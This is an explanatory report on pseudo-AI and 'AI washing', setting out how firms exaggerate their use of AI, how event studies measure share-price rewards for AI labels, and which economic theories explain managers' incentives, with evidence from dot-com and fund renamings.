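# Pseudo-AI and capital speculation: why firms attach AI labels to their business and how investors reward them

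## What counts as pseudo-AI, and how is the reward for an AI label measured?

Pseudo-AI is a business that its owners present as artificial intelligence (AI) even though people or ordinary software do the work, or no working product exists. It is the extreme case of a much more common practice, AI labelling. An AI label is any public claim that ties a company to AI, whether in its name, stock-exchange ticker, announcements, product descriptions or earnings calls (the quarterly conference calls in which managers discuss results with analysts). Many AI labels are accurate, but others exaggerate or invent a firm's use of AI or its investment in AI, which is called AI washing. An AI label can lift a share price or help a start-up raise money, and investors have to settle on a price before they know whether the label is true.

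### The range of labels

Some AI labels are accurate. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) quotes the earnings call of Alphabet, Google's parent company, for the third quarter of 2025. Alphabet reported $24 billion in capital spending, a total anyone can check against its accounts. The vast majority went to servers, data centres and networking equipment to meet demand that included AI.

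A milder form is ordinary automation sold as AI. For example, a program that flags every invoice above a fixed amount follows a rule that a person wrote and learns nothing from data, yet a vendor can sell it as "AI-powered". *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) includes this relabeling of a rules-based workflow in its typology of *AI washing*. The program may do its job well even though the label is wrong.

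Other firms present planned products as finished ones. A website might, for instance, advertise a forecasting tool that engineers are still testing. In Tech Brew's *Hype responsibly*, Akhilesh Agarwal, chief operating officer of the software firm ApexAnalytix, attributed this to marketing departments, which have an incentive to announce that everything is ready, while engineers know how much experimenting remains before a launch.

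Some companies also pass off human work as software. Expensify, which handles business expenses, billed its reading of receipts as automated while paying people small sums on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for piecework, to decipher some of them, according to press reports collected in Axios' *What we're reading* (2018). The start-ups Nate and Builder.ai later drew similar accusations on a much larger scale. Using human labour makes a business pseudo-AI only when the firm misleads customers or investors about who does the work. IAPP's *The ethical and legal ramifications of using pseudo-AI*, from an association of privacy professionals, describes human stand-ins as a common way to build a prototype, because an AI system needs large amounts of data before it can work. *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020) distinguishes "artificial intelligence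 impersonation" from two other jobs that online pieceworkers do, preparing data for AI systems and verifying their output, both of which genuine AI products rely on.

The most extreme case is a shell company, which has lost or sold its old business but keeps its stock exchange listing and takes a new name to suit an AI plan. The shoe maker Allbirds did this in 2026 when it became Smartbird.

The phrase "AI washing" was in use by July 2017, when Gartner (2017), a technology research firm, complained that vendors were applying the AI label "a little too indiscriminately". It counted more than 1,000 vendors that described themselves as AI vendors or said their products used AI. The phrase is modeled on "greenwashing", the exaggeration of a product's environmental merits. Some accounts credit the AI Now Institute at New York University with defining the term in 2019, but it was already in use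 two years earlier. "Pseudo-AI" reached a wide audience in July 2018 through an article by Olivia Solon in The Guardian about technology companies whose workers quietly did work that customers thought software was doing. In 2026 newspapers also began to use "AI washing" in a different sense, to describe employers blaming AI for layoffs that had other causes.

False AI labels also vary in seriousness. Vague praise, such as "smart" or "AI-driven", is too indefinite to test. Misleading statements make specific claims that can be checked. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged two investment advisers, one of which had called itself "the first regulated AI financial advisor", and alleged that they could not substantiate such claims. Fraud also involves an intention to obtain money by deceit. In June 2024, the SEC charged the founder of Joonko, a recruitment start-up,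 over what the agency's enforcement director called "an old-school fraud using new-school buzzwords". Courts draw finer distinctions, but these three categories are enough to interpret the evidence on prices.

A growing number of disputes don't fit neatly into any of these categories. Weiner (2026), in *Inflated AI claims are under fire*, observes that early cases were often about technology that did not exist, while many newer ones concern whether real AI changes the economics of the business. Weiner heads the North American securities litigation practice at the law firm Baker McKenzie. One of his examples is Innodata, a data engineering company whose work clearly involves AI. In early 2024, a short seller (an investor who profits when a share falls) accused Innodata of exaggerating AI's role in its business. The share price dropped 30% and a class action followed. Establishing that Innodata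 used AI does not establish how much its AI label was worth.

### Why outsiders struggle to check a claim

Customers and shareholders see what a product delivers but seldom see how it does so. A neural network, a list of rules or a worker in another country could all read the same receipt correctly. Even professional buyers have trouble judging the quality of a company's models and data. Weiner notes that this takes specialised expertise, and that private-equity firms often have to do it against the deadline of a deal. A small investor relying on a press release has far less information.

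The ambiguity of the term "AI" adds to the problem. Gartner's 2017 definition covered systems that change their behaviour based on data, without explicit programming, so it excludes the invoice rule. But computer scientists of the 1980s counted rule-based "expert systems" as AI, so a vendor could defend the label by citing a textbook. The San Francisco Fed found no standard industry classification for an AI sector, so official statistics do not settle the question either.

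US disclosure rules also don't require companies to say what they mean by AI. On December 4, 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee voted 14 to two, with two abstentions, to adopt a recommendation on AI disclosure, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the committee complained of a "lack of consistency" in what companies disclose and wanted them to define AI, describe how their boards oversee it and report on important uses. The committee can only advise. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, indicated that he saw no need for AI-specific rules and that investors could rely on the existing, principles-based ones, according to Nelson Mullins' *SEC advisory committee joins public companies in seeking AI-related disclosure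 guidance*.

Managers also make forecasts about AI, which may be sincere or reckless but can't be checked against results at the time. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) used a language model to sort sentences about productivity from some 490,000 earnings-call transcripts, covering 5,198 US firms from 2000 through 2025. About 95% of the sentences that connected productivity with AI referred to future gains, compared with roughly three-quarters of the other productivity sentences.

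### Measuring the reward

For listed companies, the standard tool is the event study. A researcher picks the day on which a firm announced its AI label, measures how far the share moved around that day and subtracts the move one would have expected anyway. What remains is the abnormal return. The simplest expectation is that the share moves with the market, so that

abnormal return = share return − market return.

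Suppose a small listed company announces on day 0 that it will put "AI" in its name. The event window starts one day earlier, in case the news leaked, and ends one day later, in case the announcement came after trading ended.

| Day | Share return | Market return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +2.0% | +0.5% | +1.5% |
| 0 | +18.0% | +1.0% | +17.0% |
| +1 | −4.0% | −0.5% | −3.5% |
| Sum (CAR) | | | +15.0% |

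The cumulative abnormal return (CAR) is the sum of a stock's abnormal returns. For a company worth $40 million beforehand, a CAR of 15% means a reward of about $6 million.

A more careful study would account for the tendency of some shares to move more than the market. Suppose past data show that this share moves 1.5% for every 1% the market moves. The expected returns then become 0.75%, 1.5% and −0.75%, and the CAR is 14.5%. The choice of benchmark hardly matters over three days, which is the method's main strength.

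A CAR measures the first reaction but not whether it lasted. To measure that, researchers use the buy-and-hold abnormal return (BHAR), which is what an investor earned by buying a share and holding it for some months, minus what a benchmark earned over the same time. The BHAR compounds returns instead of adding them up. If a share falls by half and then rises by half, its returns sum to zero, but its owner has lost 25%.

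Suppose an investor in the example buys the share at the close of day +1. Over the next six months, the share's monthly returns are −10%, −5%, +4%, −12%, −8% and −3%, while the market's are +1%, +2%, −1%, +2%, +1% and +1%.

- Share: 0.90 × 0.95 × 1.04 × 0.88 × 0.92 × 0.97 = 0.698, a loss of 30.2%.
- Market: 1.01 × 1.02 × 0.99 × 1.02 × 1.01 × 1.01 = 1.061, a gain of 6.1%.
- BHAR: −30.2% − 6.1% = −36.3%.

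The label earned a quick 15% and the buyer who arrived after the announcement lost badly. Someone who sold to that buyer did well.

The benchmark matters a great deal more over six months than over three days. If other very small companies fell 25% in the same half-year, then measured against them the BHAR is only about −5%, and most of the apparent collapse had nothing to do with AI. Event studies also have trouble isolating the label. A company that announces a new name may announce new funding or a new chief executive in the same press release, and the method assigns the whole price move to the day, not to the word "AI". (Start-ups have no daily share price, so for them researchers have to compare funding rounds and valuations instead.)

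One extreme result can distort the average CAR. Suppose ten small companies rename themselves after AI. Nine have a CAR of −2%, and the tenth, which has few shares available to trade, has a CAR of +118%. The mean is +10%, which suggests a large reward for the new name, but the median, the middle firm's result, is −2%.

The choice between average and median also matters for real shares, even those of large companies. *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing “AI”* (Butters, 2026) compared companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, by whether anyone mentioned AI on their earnings calls for the first quarter of 2026. From the end of 2025 to June 2026, shares of companies with a mention rose 13.1% on average, against 7.7% for the rest, but the median rise was 5.5% with a mention and 6.2% without. The result also depends on the dates. FactSet, the data company that employs Butters,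 had made the same comparison one quarter earlier and found that from the end of 2025 to March 10, 2026, companies that mentioned AI rose 1.5% on average, against 5.6% for the others. These figures are raw price changes, not abnormal returns, and since 97% of the information technology companies mentioned AI, the comparison is partly between technology shares and all others.

Even a properly designed study that finds a solid positive CAR does not show that investors were fools, because the label may be true and informative. The San Francisco Fed classed firms as "AI-positive" when they spoke about AI often and favourably on their calls. In the first three quarters of 2025, investment by these firms grew roughly 25 percentage points faster than investment by the rest. AI talk and AI investment therefore went together in aggregate, but the largest 1% of companies contributed 10 percentage points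 of the 11% growth in AI-positive firms' physical capital spending in 2025, mostly through Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Smaller AI-positive firms added little, though this does not show that their talk was empty, because many rent their computing from the largest companies and rent does not count as capital investment. A small company's talk about AI is therefore harder to confirm from its accounts.

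Investors can be right to pay something for a claim that turns out to be false. For example, a group of similar companies, each worth $100 million, might all announce an AI product. If investors believe that 40% of the claims are true and that a true one adds $50 million, a fair price for every company is $120 million, so each shows a 20% gain. Once investors learn which claims are true, the companies with false claims fall back to $100 million and the others rise to $150 million, which leaves the average at $120 million. Investors did not overpay on average, even though most of the companies fell. Showing overpricing therefore takes stronger evidence than a jump followed by some falls, such as a negative BHAR across the whole group or a jump on a label that public information already contradicted.

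### How many companies mention AI

Between March 15 and June 11, 2026, 337 of 498 S&P 500 companies (68%) had the term "AI" come up on their calls. Butters reports that this is the highest number in ten years, compared with a five-year average of 164. The count includes every company whose transcript contains the term, whether it came up once in passing or was discussed at length.

Other definitions give very different numbers. Metal, a firm that sells AI software, found that 85% of Fortune 500 companies mention AI in their annual reports, up from 29% in 2022, CIO Dive reported. The San Francisco Fed used a much stricter test. It searched for a longer list of phrases, including "machine learning" and "neural network", subtracted negative words from positive ones in the sentences that contained them, and adjusted for the length of the call. Almost 25% of US public firms scored high enough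 to count as AI-positive in the third quarter of 2025. Morgan Stanley counted only companies that cited measurable benefits from adopting AI, and found that 25% of the S&P 500 did so in the second quarter of 2026, up from 14% a year earlier. As The Next Web's *A quarter of the S&P now claims measurable AI benefits* points out, these companies spoke of a measurable benefit but did not necessarily publish the measurement.

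## Why would a manager attach an AI label that the business does not support?

An unsupported AI label can pay because the share price may rise well before investors find out what the company really does. In the meantime, the company can sell new shares, its executives can sell their own, and a failing business can gain time. Economists worked out most of the reasons decades ago, in papers about dividends, takeovers, job applicants and used cars. The theories differ on whether investors believe the label, which affects who loses money.

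### Selling overpriced shares

Suppose a firm has 10 million shares worth $2 each. It announces an AI plan that its business does not support, its share price rises to $8, and it sells 5 million new shares for $40 million. The firm now owns its old business, worth $20 million, plus the cash. The outcome depends on how the managers use the money.

| | Firm keeps the cash | Firm spends it on projects worth half their cost |
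|---|---|---|
| Old business | $20m | $20m |
| What the $40m becomes | $40m | $20m |
| Later value of each share | $4.00 | $2.67 |
| Old holders (10m shares) | gain $20m | gain $6.7m |
| New buyers (5m shares) | lose $20m | lose $26.7m |
| Value destroyed | none | $20m |

If the firm keeps the cash, the label only moves $20 million from new buyers to old holders. Old holders still gain if the firm wastes half the cash. They gain as long as the $40 million produces more than $10 million of value, so they have little financial reason to stop bad spending. Shareholders normally dislike dilution, the fall in their share of a company when it issues new stock, but here two-thirds of the company after the stock sale is worth more than all of it before.

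The example assumes that the market absorbs 5 million new shares at $8. If the sale pushed the price down to $5, the firm would raise $25 million, each share would later be worth $3, and the old holders' gain would shrink to $10 million. If the firm sold no shares, the price would rise and fall back without making the firm any richer, and only old holders who sold near the top would profit.

### Catering to what investors overpay for

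In *A Catering Theory of Dividends*, Baker and Wurgler (2002) proposed that managers cater to investors by supplying a feature when investors overpay for it and withdrawing it when they don't. They studied the decision to pay dividends, but the theory extends easily to labels. It assumes that some investors want a feature for reasons unrelated to the firm's value, and that their demand varies over time; that informed traders cannot fully correct the resulting prices; and that managers notice and respond.

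Investors respond to labels partly because their attention is limited. They sort thousands of shares into groups such as "utilities" or "tech stocks", and Baker and Wurgler suggest that many investors want to know, or can process, only the group's label. An AI label can therefore move a company into a sought-after group without anyone reading its accounts.

In the model, "category investors" value a share by its group and overlook what it costs the firm to join. Arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing, know both the true value and the cost. The price falls somewhere between the two groups' valuations, closer to whichever group can bear more risk. The manager puts a weight λ on long-run value and 1 − λ on today's price, and adopts the feature when

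price premium > [λ / (1 − λ)] × long-run cost.

Suppose category investors think a share is worth $3 more with an AI label and account for three-quarters of the market's capacity to bear risk, and the label will eventually cost the firm 20 cents a share. The premium is 0.75 × $3.00 − 0.25 × $0.20 = $2.20. A manager with λ = 0.9 requires a premium of more than 9 × $0.20 = $1.80, and so adopts the label. A more patient manager, with λ = 0.95, requires more than $3.80 and declines. If arbitrageurs accounted for three-quarters of the capacity instead, the premium would be only 60 cents and both managers would decline.

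Unsupported labels should be most common when investors are paying a lot for shares in AI companies, when labels cost little to adopt, when informed traders can do little to correct prices, and when managers are impatient. Baker and Wurgler cite changing a company's name to cater to investors as a case that involves no real sacrifice of long-run value, though they accept that many firms that added "dot com" to their names were also changing their business.

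Their evidence on dividends is fairly strong. They measured how highly the market valued dividend-paying firms relative to others, and this premium alone explained 60% of the yearly variation in how many firms started paying dividends. After years when unusually many firms started, dividend payers returned nine percentage points a year less than other firms over the next three years, which suggests that investors had overpaid for them.

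Citizens Utilities also came close to a natural experiment, because from 1956 to 1989 it had two classes of shares, one paying dividends in cash and the other in stock. Its charter required the payouts to have equal pre-tax value, but the stock payout was actually worth about 10% more. Investors still priced the cash class too highly given its lower payout and tax disadvantage, and the relative price of the two classes varied widely. News about the business could hardly explain this, since both classes were claims on the same company.

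One serious objection to catering is that supply should catch up with demand. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes argued in 1974 that if firms could raise their share prices by changing their dividends, many would do so until the premium disappeared. The objection is stronger for AI labels than for dividends because a label costs so little to produce. Two-thirds of S&P 500 companies mention AI on their earnings calls, so a mention alone can hardly set a firm apart. A premium can survive only if demand grows faster than companies can relabel themselves, or if investors reward something rarer than a mention, such as a complete change of name.

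The other objection is that managers may be no better than investors at spotting a mispriced share. *Rational Stock Market Catering* points out that professionals manage much of the money in the market, so it is not clear that a typical manager is more financially sophisticated than a typical investor. That may be right about judging whether the whole AI sector is too expensive, but a manager with an unsupported label only needs to know that the company has no AI product when the market thinks it does.

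A manager does not have to be impatient, either. In a later survey, Baker and Wurgler (2011), in *Behavioral Corporate Finance*, wrote the manager's objective in a more general form:

λ × [f(K) − K + e × δ] + (1 − λ) × δ.

Here f(K) − K is the value of the firm's investments minus their cost, δ is the amount by which the market overvalues the firm, and e is the fraction of the firm that it sells. After the share sale in the example, the market values the company at 15 million × $8 = $120 million, but it is worth $60 million, so δ is $60 million. New buyers own a third of the company, so e × δ is $20 million, which equals the old holders' gain. This term remains even when λ = 1, so a manager who is entirely loyal to long-term shareholders can still make money for them by misleading new ones.

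### Why informed traders do not correct the price

An investor who sees through the label could short the shares by borrowing them, selling them at $8 and buying them back later at $4. If enough people did this, the price would never reach $8. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) explained that too few may do so because most such trades need capital, and the traders with the right expertise mainly manage money for clients who judge them by recent returns.

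If a fund with $10 million shorts 500,000 of the example company's shares at $8 and the price falls to $4, the fund makes $2 million. But if growing enthusiasm for AI first doubles the price to $16, the fund is down $4 million, and its clients cannot tell whether the manager was unlucky or wrong. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, the fund shrinks by the loss multiplied by a factor, a, which measures how sensitive clients are to performance. With a = 1.5, the fund shrinks by $6 million, of which $4 million is losses and $2 million is withdrawals. It now has $4 million left and owes shares that would cost $8 million to buy back. It has to close at least part of the position just when the bet has become most attractive, and its buying pushes the price up further. A careful fund manager foresees this and makes a smaller bet from the start.

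Shleifer and Vishny modelled the opposite error, an asset that pessimistic traders had underpriced. The same reasoning applies to overpriced shares, but short sellers also have to find shares to borrow and pay for the loan. They can gain at most the price at which they sold, while their losses have no upper limit.

The company faces none of these obstacles, since it can issue more shares. Baker and Wurgler compare a finance chief who issues stock at $50 with a fund manager who shorts it at the same price. If the stock doubles, the finance chief may regret not having waited but keeps the job, while the fund manager may lose clients and possibly a career. Issuing new shares pushes an inflated price part of the way back towards true value. But the company, which is best able to correct the overpricing, also profits from it and often caused it.

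### When investors are not fooled

Catering requires investors who make mistakes, but Jeremy Stein showed that managers can behave badly even when investors make far fewer mistakes, or none. In *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia* (Stein, 1988), shareholders are imperfectly informed, so a temporary fall in earnings can make a sound company look poor, and a buyer might then take it over for less than it is worth. Managers who fear this boost current profits even though doing so harms the company's future. *AI Washing* (Li, 2025) applies the same idea to managers who, under pressure from the share price, talk about AI instead of investing in it.

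The version in Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, is more surprising because the market gets the price right. Each year's earnings combine a lasting part and a temporary part, and investors use the total to forecast the future. Managers can secretly raise this year's earnings by giving up a larger amount next year, for instance by neglecting customer service. They plan to sell a fraction π of their shares at today's price, or, equivalently, face a probability π of a takeover at that price. They keep moving earnings forward until the last dollar gained this year costs next year's earnings

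[(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα / r],

where r is the return that shareholders require and α is the weight investors put on current earnings when they predict later ones. If managers care nothing for today's price, π is zero and the cost is 1 + r, which is the best level for shareholders. With r = 10%, π = 10% and α = 0.2, it is $1.47. These managers turn down any hidden investment that returns less than 47%, although shareholders would want everything above 10%.

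Investors anticipate this and discount the reported figures, so on average they don't overpay for the shares. Managers still have a reason to exaggerate, because investors would apply the same discount to honest figures and undervalue the company. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all were honest but each gains by exaggerating. He was replying to Michael Jensen, who had argued that managers who care about their share price have no reason to be short-sighted in an efficient market.

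Stein wrote about earnings, but his argument could plausibly apply to AI claims too. Once investors expect every company to exaggerate its AI plans a little, they discount all such claims, and a company that describes its modest plans accurately looks as if it has none. The pressure to exaggerate may be greatest at companies under the least earnings pressure, such as start-ups. Stein notes that a start-up's current earnings are a poor guide to its future, so investors give them less weight. They have to judge the company on something else, and a claim about technology is an obvious candidate. Aghion and Stein (2008) studied a related interaction, in which investors' emphasis and companies' strategies shift together between growth and profit margins.

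In a survey by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, which Baker and Wurgler cite, 41% of finance chiefs said they would pass up a worthwhile project just to meet analysts' forecast of earnings per share. The scenarios were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that many managers would sacrifice value to meet a forecast. Adding a few sentences about AI to an earnings call is a small step compared with cancelling a good project.

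### Why honest firms cannot easily set themselves apart

A company with real AI would like investors to know it, which requires a credible signal. Spence (1973) showed in *Job Market Signaling* that a signal distinguishes strong candidates from weak ones only if the strong ones need less money or effort to acquire it.

In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. A unit of education costs the weaker workers 1 and the stronger workers 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. Weaker workers don't study, because 1.5 units would cost them 1.5 and raise their pay by only 1. Stronger workers do, because the same education costs them 0.75. The employer's belief that educated workers are better then proves correct, even if education taught them nothing. But if the required education cost every worker 0.1, everyone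 would get it, so it would reveal nothing about them and the employer would pay everyone the average of what workers are worth.

A company with weak technology can call itself "AI-powered" almost as easily as one with strong technology, so investors learn little from the label. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) argues that generative AI has made the problem worse, because a sophisticated account of a company's technology now takes about the same effort to write whether or not the technology exists. Investors can learn more from signals that a weak company would struggle to copy, such as letting customers test a product on their own data or publishing results that outsiders can reproduce.

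Spence limited his model to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. This condition fits a small company hoping for one big share sale better than it fits Microsoft, which will report to the same investors for years.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how a market can collapse when buyers can't tell good products from bad. Its example is a used-car market in which quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Each car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times that to a buyer, so both could gain from any sale. But at a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at less than 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth an average of 0.75 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay 1. The same happens at any other price, so nobody trades. Akerlof concluded that dishonesty does harm by driving out honest business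 as well as by losing buyers money.

If Akerlof's argument applied fully to AI, the owners of good companies would refuse to sell shares at a price that reflects the average claim. Mostly weak companies would remain in the market, and investors would eventually stop buying. The boom in AI funding shows that the market has not collapsed this way. Investors may be able to check more than Akerlof's buyers could, particularly large investors who can demand access to a product before investing. They may also be overestimating the proportion of honest companies, which would be the kind of mistake that catering theory describes.

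### The chance of getting caught

These models mostly leave out punishment. A simple way to add it is to say that a manager will attach a false label when

w × G > q × L,

where G is the expected rise in the company's value, w is the weight the manager puts on that short-run gain, q is the chance of getting caught and L is the penalty, including lawsuits, a lost job and damage to the manager's reputation.

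In the share example, the label raises the value of the original 10 million shares by $60 million. If the manager personally keeps 5% of that gain, w × G is $3 million. A 10% chance of a $10 million penalty has an expected cost of $1 million, so the manager expects to come out $2 million ahead by using the label. Honesty would be the better choice only if the manager expected the chance of getting caught to be above 30%.

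Managers can influence q through their wording. *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* (2026) argues that AI washing often has few legal or reputational consequences because outsiders have no reliable sign of what a company can do. *AI Washing* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, says regulators and private plaintiffs are aggressively challenging exaggerated claims. Both can be true because the vaguest claims are hard to disprove, while specific ones invite lawsuits. A specific claim probably also moves the share price more, so the manager has to weigh that effect against the risk of a lawsuit.

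A penalty also helps to restore Spence's missing condition. If only false claims are punished, making the same claim costs a dishonest company more than an honest one, and labels become informative again. In practice, it is often unclear whether a claim is true or false, as in the Innodata dispute.

The formula also suggests that managers of companies short of cash will be the most tempted. A profitable company has a reputation and future earnings to lose. For a company with a few months of cash left, L may be small, because the managers would lose their jobs anyway without the label.

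### What managers stand to gain

The theories point to several motives, and one label can serve more than one of them.

- Raising money is the most direct motive. A higher price brings in more cash for each new share, and it also lets a company buy other businesses with overpriced stock. Lenders may respond as well. *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* cites evidence from China that symbolic talk about AI helps companies get bank loans.
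- Some companies need a higher price to stay on a stock exchange. Nasdaq, for example, generally requires a share price of at least $1. For a stock at 80 cents, even a temporary rise can be valuable. Companies can also merge several shares into one to lift the price, but that does nothing to attract new buyers.
- Executives with shares or options benefit personally. Li found that US companies whose executives had more riding on the share price were more likely to increase their AI talk without a matching increase in AI staff. Shareholders could write pay contracts that reward patience, but those who hope to sell to someone more optimistic may not want to. Patrick Bolton, José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong showed that the best contract for such shareholders can encourage short-term behaviour.
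- Keeping up with rivals is the motive closest to Stein's trap. A manager may think the talk is silly and still worry about being the only one who doesn't join in.
- Customers, business partners and staff may respond to the label too. Debevoise notes that AI phrases can attract customers and help a business stand out when its owners want to sell it. As for staff, the finance scholars Nittai Bergman and Dirk Jenter argued that companies can save money by paying optimistic employees in overvalued stock options.

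A label aimed at customers need not be designed to move the share price at all, although investors will read it as well.

### When the label is honest

There is also an innocent explanation, which accounts for more of the evidence than one might expect. Companies do change their business, and they use a new name or an announcement to tell people. A struggling firm may have good reason to try something new, since it has little to lose by giving up its old business. Investors may know that the plan will probably fail and still be right to pay for it. Spence compared hiring someone to buying a lottery ticket, and buying shares in a company that has just moved into AI is similar.

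Suppose a company worth $20 million announces a real AI venture. The venture has a 5% chance of succeeding, which would make the company worth $400 million. If it fails, the company will have wasted $4 million and be worth $16 million. A fair price is 0.05 × $400 million + 0.95 × $16 million = $35.2 million, so the shares should rise by 76% on the announcement. On average, 19 out of 20 such companies will then lose more than half of their new value, even if their managers were honest and investors judged the odds correctly.

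In a sample of 20 such companies, there is a 36% chance that none succeeds. A study of that sample would then record a big jump followed by an average loss of 55%, which looks just like a bubble. A sample needs 59 companies to have a 95% chance of including at least one winner. Researchers with a small sample of AI name changes therefore can't rule out the innocent explanation from returns alone, however bad the returns look.

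Stein warns that the initial stock price reaction to an investment announcement may be very weak evidence of whether managers are behaving well. Prices tend to rise when companies announce more investment, and some economists took this to mean that managers weren't short-sighted. But short-sighted managers accept only exceptionally good projects, so the announcement of one is especially good news. Investors can therefore be right to bid up the price even when managers are short-sighted.

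### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations do make different predictions about what happens after the label appears.

| Evidence | Catering | Stein's trap | Honest change of business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average abnormal return after the first reaction, across all labelled firms | Negative | About zero | About zero |
| AI staff, spending and products | Little change | Less than the talk implies | A rise, if the plan goes ahead |
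| Price reaction to a label that public records already contradict | A jump | Little or none | Not applicable |
| Timing | When investors pay most for AI | When investors judge firms by their AI talk | When the technology or the firm's prospects change |

Timing is the weakest of these tests because both catering and the innocent explanation predict a wave of AI labels during a boom. When AI shares are expensive, firms can raise money for AI cheaply, so honest projects that made no sense a year earlier become worth trying.

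A company's later actions are much more informative. Li, for instance, compared AI talk on earnings calls with the number of AI jobs on employees' résumés and with later AI patents. Such evidence takes time to appear, and relying on it can be unfair to companies that buy AI from a supplier instead of building it. A retailer could make good use of a rented model without employing any AI researchers. It is also unfair to companies whose honest plans failed early, because those plans leave as little evidence as fake ones. In these cases, the best evidence is often what managers knew and wrote at the time, which usually comes out only in court.

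Share sales can also help show whether a manager believes the label. Baker and Wurgler also describe managers who overestimate their own companies. These managers think the shares are undervalued even when the market price is correct, so they never see a good time to issue stock. A manager who knows the label is empty has good reason to sell quickly. A company building data centres has to raise money whatever its managers believe, so the managers' sales of their own shares are better evidence of their beliefs than the company's sales.

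## What happened when firms added ".com" or "blockchain" to their names?

When companies added ".com" or a similar internet term to their names in 1998 and 1999, their shares returned an average of 74 percentage points more than expected over the ten days around the announcement. For a company worth $40 million, that would have meant an extra gain of almost $30 million. Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau found this in a sample of 95 companies and published it in 2001 as *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*.

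Before the dot-com boom, changing a company's name did little for its share price. *How Much Is Blockchain Related News Worth?* (Ji and Jiang, 2023) summarises two older studies of corporate renaming in general. One found an abnormal return of 1.62% over 21 days and the other 0.4% over two days, but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. This suggests that investors in the late 1990s were responding to the association with the internet rather than to the name change itself.

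The gain hardly depended on how much internet business a company had. Rau writes in *Name Changes*, an overview of this research, that "a mere association with the Internet" seemed to be enough. If the new name had worked by informing investors, its effect should have varied, because they would have learned little about a company already known for its website and a lot about one just moving online. The similar gains suggest that investors responded to the word itself. But dividing 95 volatile stocks by internet involvement leaves small groups in which even a large difference could go unnoticed, so this finding is less certain than the gain itself.

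The study also found no decline after the announcement, and Rau describes the increase in value as permanent. Catering theory predicts a later fall, so this result counts against the view that investors overpaid. The most likely explanation is timing, because the companies changed their names in 1998 and 1999 and internet shares kept rising until March 2000. The months after the announcements were therefore mostly boom months, and the study can't show that the gain outlasted the boom.

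### Taking ".com" off again

After the crash of 2000, few companies added ".com" to their names and many removed it. Cooper, Rau and three co-authors studied the removals in a 2005 paper and found a cumulative abnormal return of about 64% over the 60 days around the announcement. Techdirt's *New Names Good For Dot-Coms* (2002), a press note on an early version of the study, reported that companies that had both added and dropped ".com" did best overall.

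Adding a word and later removing it probably could not both make a business more valuable unless what investors wanted had changed in between. Catering theory predicts this pattern. Rau likewise concludes that managers rationally time name changes to exploit investors' biases.

The 64% is weaker evidence than the 74%, though. A result over 60 days depends much more on the benchmark, especially in such a turbulent market. A company may also have dropped ".com" because it was closing a website that lost money, which would be good news even without a name change.

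### Why mutual funds give a cleaner test

A mutual fund pools its investors' money in a portfolio and sells and buys back shares at the portfolio's value divided by the number of shares. A new name therefore can only change how much money comes in, since it can't inflate the share price. Funds also publish their holdings, so a researcher can check whether the portfolio fits the name, which is far harder with a company's technology.

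*Changing Names with Style* (Cooper, Gulen and Rau, 2005) studied funds that renamed themselves after a fashionable investment style. Over the following year, these funds took in an average of 28% more money than expected, but their performance did not improve. The inflow was similar whether or not a fund's holdings matched its new name.

The most informative part of the study is the funds whose holdings did not match their new names. A company's name change often coincides with other news, but these funds attracted money even though their portfolios did not follow the style in the name. Inflows were also larger for fashionable names. PLANSPONSOR's *Mutual Fund Name Change May Equal Gain*, which reports figures from an earlier draft, put the inflow at 30% for these names, 26% more than for unfashionable ones.

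Managers still chose when to rename their funds, and they did so under pressure. The funds had an abnormal outflow of about 5% in the year before the change, according to Rau. Some funds might have recovered without a new name, and some may have advertised more after the change.

*The Exclamation Mark of Cain*, published by the Bank of Israel, examines a case in which a regulator required certain risky mutual funds to add an exclamation mark to their names. Their net flows fell significantly, mainly because less new money came in, and the effect came from retail investors. The funds then took on more of the risk that the mark was meant to flag. Because the funds did not choose the mark, the drop in flows is strong evidence that a label can move money by itself. However, the mark warned of a real risk, so investors who heeded it were not necessarily making a mistake.

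Later research on funds that added environmental, social and governance (ESG) terms to their names has produced less consistent results. *Greenwashing with Style* (2023) covered 2,292 such name changes and found an abnormal inflow of 13.87% over a year. The funds improved their ESG measures on average, but retail investors invested whether or not a particular fund had improved. *Renaming with purpose*, by Gibbon, Derwall and colleagues, studied 740 retail and 317 institutional share classes and found only mixed evidence that the new names raised inflows.

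The results need some adjustment before they apply to companies. People who bought into a misnamed fund still paid a fair price for the portfolio, so they lost less than someone who buys an overpriced share. Since 2001, US funds have also had to invest at least 80% of their holdings in whatever their names suggest, while no comparable rule limits what an ordinary company may call itself. The fund rule may not have worked well, however. Ji and Jiang cite a 2017 study by Espenlaub, Haq and Khurshed, which found that funds changed their names without adjusting their portfolios, attracted more money and then delivered disappointing returns.

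### From iced tea to blockchain

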